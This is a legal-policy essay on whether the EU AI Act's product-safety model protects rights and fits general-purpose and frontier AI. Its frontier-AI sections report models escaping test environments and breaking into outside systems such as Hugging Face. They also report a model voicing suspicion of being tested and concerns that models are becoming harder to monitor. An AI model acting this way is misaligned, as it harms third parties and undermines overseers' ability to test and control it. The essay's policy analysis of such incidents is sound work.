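Sending more AI systems to notified bodies would not fully protect fundamental rights. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was responsible for assessing its quality system. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and sued the certifier. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), the Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. It had to act only if there was evidence that the devices might not meet the requirements. Patients' right to compensation from a certifier that failed in its duties depended on national law.

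The EU has since required surprise audits of medical device makers. The AI Act requires notified bodies to audit the few providers they assess periodically, but it does not require surprise audits. An auditor who sees only the records a company has prepared for the visit could miss bias in a hiring tool as easily as the wrong silicone in an implant.

### What affected people can do

Under the draft Act, people harmed by an AI system could not complain to the authorities enforcing it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, as quoted in Jotwell, thought the draft lacked a "bottom-up force" to hold regulators to account for weak enforcement. Kaminski found the absence of individual rights even more striking, since EU data protection law grants many.

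The final Act improved the protection of fundamental rights by requiring some deployers, under Article 27, to assess a high-risk system's effects on those rights before first using it. They must set out who could suffer harm, how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The duty covers public bodies, private companies providing public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a CV-screening tool does not have to make this assessment.

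Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. A rejected applicant could ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but Article 86 does not give them a right to a new decision.

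The complaints procedure also gives individuals weaker protection than data protection law does. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, conclude that the Act still gives individuals no right of redress. Under data protection law, a person can complain to the national authority and take it to court if the response is unsatisfactory. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority takes complaints into account in its work, but the Act does not guarantee the complainant a ruling. Kaminski and Selbst allow that national courts may be able to apply some of the Act's provisions directly.

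They trace such weaknesses to the choice to treat AI as a product instead of a bureaucratic process. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why this choice matters. The tax authority used a risk-scoring system that counted foreign nationality against parents, and officials then demanded full repayment from families over small errors. A check before the system went into use might have caught the nationality factor, but it would not have changed the harsh repayment rules or given the parents a fair hearing. Article 27 requires an assessment that partly covers the process around the system, but the public body carries it out itself.

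Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", meaning hard law around a softer body of technical standards. The Act allows large fines, but if the standards require only good procedures, a company can follow them all and still sell a tool that discriminates.

### Can member states go further?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worried about how much the draft Act covered, because an internal market law limits what national governments can add to it. Most of the draft's duties applied to high-risk systems, but its harmonised rules covered the sale and use of all AI systems. A government might therefore be unable to limit the carbon footprint of ordinary AI systems, even though the draft set no limit of its own. Product laws do not usually block national rules in areas where they impose no requirements.

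Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw a clear conflict between the AI Act and national rules on selling AI, and a less certain one with national rules on using it. They gave the example of a French law that requires public bodies to be open about their algorithms, which France might have had to stop applying to systems outside the high-risk list.

The final Act settles some of this uncertainty. Article 2(11) allows national laws and collective agreements that give workers more protection when employers use AI, so a government can limit how employers monitor their staff with it. Member states may also pass stricter laws on the use of remote biometric identification, such as face matching in public places. But a government would find it much harder to require every hiring tool to pass an outside assessment before sale, because the Act already prescribes self-assessment. For many other uses, how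 far national law can go will remain unclear until the Court of Justice rules.

### The laws that still apply

The best argument for the product model is that it does not have to protect rights alone. Data protection and equality law still apply, and a CE marking is no defence against a discrimination claim. The *James Elliott* ruling supports this argument, because the Court held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided, under national sales law, whether the rock was fit for its purpose.

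A woman who believes a CV-screening tool rejected her because of her sex can sue the employer. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The AI Act should make such facts easier to find, because Article 77 lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights see the documentation that providers must keep.

Somebody has to suspect discrimination before challenging it, and a rejected applicant usually sees only her own rejection. In *Meister* (C-415/10), the Court of Justice held in 2012 that an unsuccessful applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though a refusal to say could count against the employer. The AI Act's right to an explanation will help a little, but it won't show her how the tool treated other applicants. Checks before the sale therefore remain valuable, even if they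 cannot settle what is lawful.

ANEC has proposed giving such questions to an independent body inside the Commission rather than to private organisations. This body could decide which between-group differences providers must investigate or correct, while the standards committees worked out how to measure them. The Commission could already give such decisions legal force as common specifications, if the conditions in Article 41 were met. Equality bodies and the public would then know who had made the decision and could challenge it openly. The courts would still decide individual cases, but they would have better evidence than a company's own view of what counts as fair.

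## Does the model fit general-purpose and frontier AI?

A CV-screening tool may be hard to test, but it has a clear purpose, whereas the models behind ChatGPT have no single use. The product model also assumes that a maker can check the parts it buys, that a product does no harm before it goes on sale, and that it changes little after assessment. These assumptions are roughly true of a toy train but much less true of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, especially the most capable ones, which developers call frontier models.

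### A product without a purpose

A conventional risk assessment starts from the product's intended use and the misuse its maker can reasonably foresee. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) explained why this approach does not work for GPAI models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in a text, but an assessor can infer almost nothing from that about what people will do with it. A system that advises on a few medical conditions needs different tests from one that interviews job applicants, and GPT-4 could be used for either. Discussions of risk therefore tend to focus on generic dangers, such as hate speech or leaks of personal data, and leave much of the assessment to the companies that build on the model.

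A seller can also avoid some rules by not specifying what a system is for. In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the draft Act banned the sale of AI systems intended to manipulate people in harmful ways. A vendor could instead sell a general-purpose system and let the customer configure it for manipulation. Few vendors would admit that they intended manipulation, and some companies already sold stalking software as a way for parents to track their children.

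The final Act partly closed this gap by extending the ban to manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour, whatever the vendor's objective. But the high-risk rules still depend on purpose, so an employer who sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs may take on a provider's duties with little means of fulfilling them.

### Parts that the final maker cannot inspect

A toymaker who buys paint can have a laboratory test it for lead. A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's model usually can't see the model's training data or find out how the developer tested the model, so it can only look for bias in what the finished tool does.

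Most safety standards for software assume that the developer controls the data, the design and the testing. Pouget and Zuhdi were unsure how far companies could correct a model's faults by training it further. They saw a useful precedent in medical software, where a manufacturer may use off-the-shelf components but must assess their safety and add controls and tests if the supplier's documentation is inadequate.

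The final Act partly follows this idea. Article 53 requires a model's provider to tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. However, documentation is less reliable than inspection, and Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has had to pursue providers that had not published even the required public summary of their training data.

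The model's provider and the company selling the hiring tool also have separate legal duties, each covering its own product. If the tool rejects women because of something in the model, the high-risk rules make the tool's seller responsible, even though it knows less about the cause than the model's provider does.

### Harm before anything goes on sale

A toy train can't choke a child while it is still in the factory, but an AI model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Anthropic and Google have each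 reported that one of their models got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing.

Developers also use models they haven't released. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Apollo, which studies AI safety, is most concerned about companies using such models to automate AI research, since a model could then help build its successor before either was available to customers.

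Whether the Act covers internal uses of a model is disputed. According to *Are You a GPAI Model Provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, purely internal use is generally outside the Act unless it is essential to providing a product or service or affects individuals' rights. The Commission's guidelines treat these two kinds of use as placing the model on the market, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal deployment and tests them against the objections, the most complicated of which is the exemption for research.

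Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not seem to fit an escape. However, Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run.

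The Commission's reading is persuasive for a model the company later sells, since nobody can assess the risks of development once it is over. The reading is weaker for a model that never leaves the company, because the Act defines a model's provider as someone who places it on the market.

### Products that keep changing

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022) found the framework effective overall but identified a related weakness in ordinary product law. The framework focuses on the moment when a product is placed on the market, while repair and recycling might call for "a more dynamic notion of compliance". This finding was about the circular economy, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. But some AI systems change as people use them, whereas a refurbished washing machine changes only when somebody works on it.

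The difficulty is greatest with AI agents, which plan and carry out actions through other software with little human involvement. A recruitment agent might read CVs, book interviews, send rejections and remember how recruiters respond. If the recruiters keep passing over people with career breaks, the agent may start to score them lower, although nobody has altered the product. Under the Act's test for a substantial modification, someone must then decide whether the provider foresaw this change in the original assessment.

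In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They would still keep the product model. They think the Act's definition of an AI system already covers agents, and that a provider should begin by listing everything the agent can do, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This advice is sensible for a recruitment agent with access to a calendar and an email account, but much harder to follow for an agent that can write and run its own code. As of early 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, had published no guidance specifically about agents.

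### Tests that nobody has agreed on

Even a model that never changed would be hard to assess, because standards need accepted tests. For example, the EU's technical rules for HIV diagnostic tests prescribe how many experiments to run, who should run them, what to measure and what score is good enough. In March 2024, Pouget and Zuhdi found nothing comparable for AI. The Commission's research centre had examined eight promising AI standards and rated the maturity and detail of all of them as middling or poor. Some standards organisations had suggested that the EU should not use its product framework for requirements that involve subjective testing. The safety policies that leading AI companies published for a British summit in 2023 showed no consensus on how to make GPAI models safe.

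Some of this is now out of date. Leading developers have since signed up to a common set of safety procedures, and the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI exists, though it covers management rather than performance. There are still no agreed passing scores. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, last updated July 2025) says that even the standards for high-risk systems are unlikely to contain numerical limits like those for lead in food, because AI is too varied and experts have too little experience with it. GPAI models are even more varied than high-risk systems.

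A model may also behave differently during a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that, in November 2026, Anthropic said its new Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Volkswagen's diesel cars once passed emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to recognise the test, but an AI model can recognise a test without anyone deliberately programming it to.

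### What the final Act did instead

The duties in the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Under Article 53, every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

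Heavier duties apply to models with **systemic risk**, meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

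6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same data would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and fall below it.

This threshold depends on how much computation went into making a product rather than on what the product is for. A developer can work out that amount before training begins, which is an advantage. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. The Commission can therefore change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission when its model meets the threshold, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

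Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

Article 56 provides for codes of practice that explain how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the first, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories with the most capable models promise, among other things, to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. But each company proposes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as the maker of a hiring tool currently chooses its own passing score.

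The Code is more specific about organisation. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies must decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that it works. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The chapter drops the best-known parts of the product model and keeps some of the others:

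| | High-risk AI system | GPAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the duties | Intended purpose or role in a regulated product | Generality, plus capability for systemic risk |
| Main legal trigger | Placing on the market or first use | Placing on the market |
| Conformity assessment before release | Required | None |
| Notified body | Required in some cases | None |
| CE marking | Required | None |
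| Harmonised standards | Give a presumption of conformity | Would give a presumption of conformity |
| Main supervisor | National authorities | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Power to order withdrawal or recall | Yes | Yes |

A developer can therefore release a frontier model without a certificate or anyone's approval, but it must first evaluate the model and deal with its risks.

The Act provides for harmonised standards for GPAI models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The Commission presents the Code as a comparable tool, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. A company that follows the Code can cite it as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still find that the company has broken the law. The Act also allows common specifications for these models,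 but under the text adopted in 2024 the Commission must first request a standard.

### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales. By late September the Office had sent its first formal requests for information, about security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release.

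OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies for more information in November: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

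*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations may follow in December or January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission pursues that argument, it will test whether the duties begin before a model is on the market.

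Regulators also need to hear about such incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required OpenAI to report that incident but may not require reports of future ones. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a software package repository.

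The power to recall a model comes from product law, where a recall can get a dangerous toy out of people's homes. It may be of limited use for a model that was never on sale, because there are no customers to return it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down one model and switched to another. Pandit suggested measures to prevent the next incident, such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

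### A concession or an extension?

One could read the separate chapter as an admission that the product model fails for GPAI. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, comes closest to this view. He told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market, which makes it unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. Pouget and Zuhdi also concluded that traditional ways of assessing risk do not work for GPAI, but they wanted better standards for it rather than a different kind of law.

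The Commission and Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act for the European Parliament, think the law can handle general-purpose and frontier AI. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Benifei agrees that the legal powers exist but wants the AI Office to have more staff, expertise and political support. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) offers a less reassuring version of this view. It argues that the Act treats AI as a product but also works as a space for constant experiment, which makes the rules less stable.

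The first reading is right about assessment before release. Legislators dropped the check that gives a CE marking its meaning, with good reason, because nobody could have said what tests a general-purpose model had to pass. The second reading is right that duties to evaluate models, report incidents and answer to a central supervisor can work without that check. But the doubt over the summer's incidents comes from a part of product law that legislators kept. If the duties clearly began with training, whether or not the developer ever sold the model, the research exemption would matter far less.

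Some authors would go further and require permission in advance. *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2024) proposes making certain AI systems unlawful by default until the developer has justified them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) discusses licences for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them. The EU already has a similar system for medicines. Companies need approval before testing them on people and again before selling them.

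Others want closer supervision under the existing law. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in evaluations. This is the more practical first step, because a licensing authority would need the same ability to check companies' claims and would also have to decide how safe a model must be before anyone may use it.
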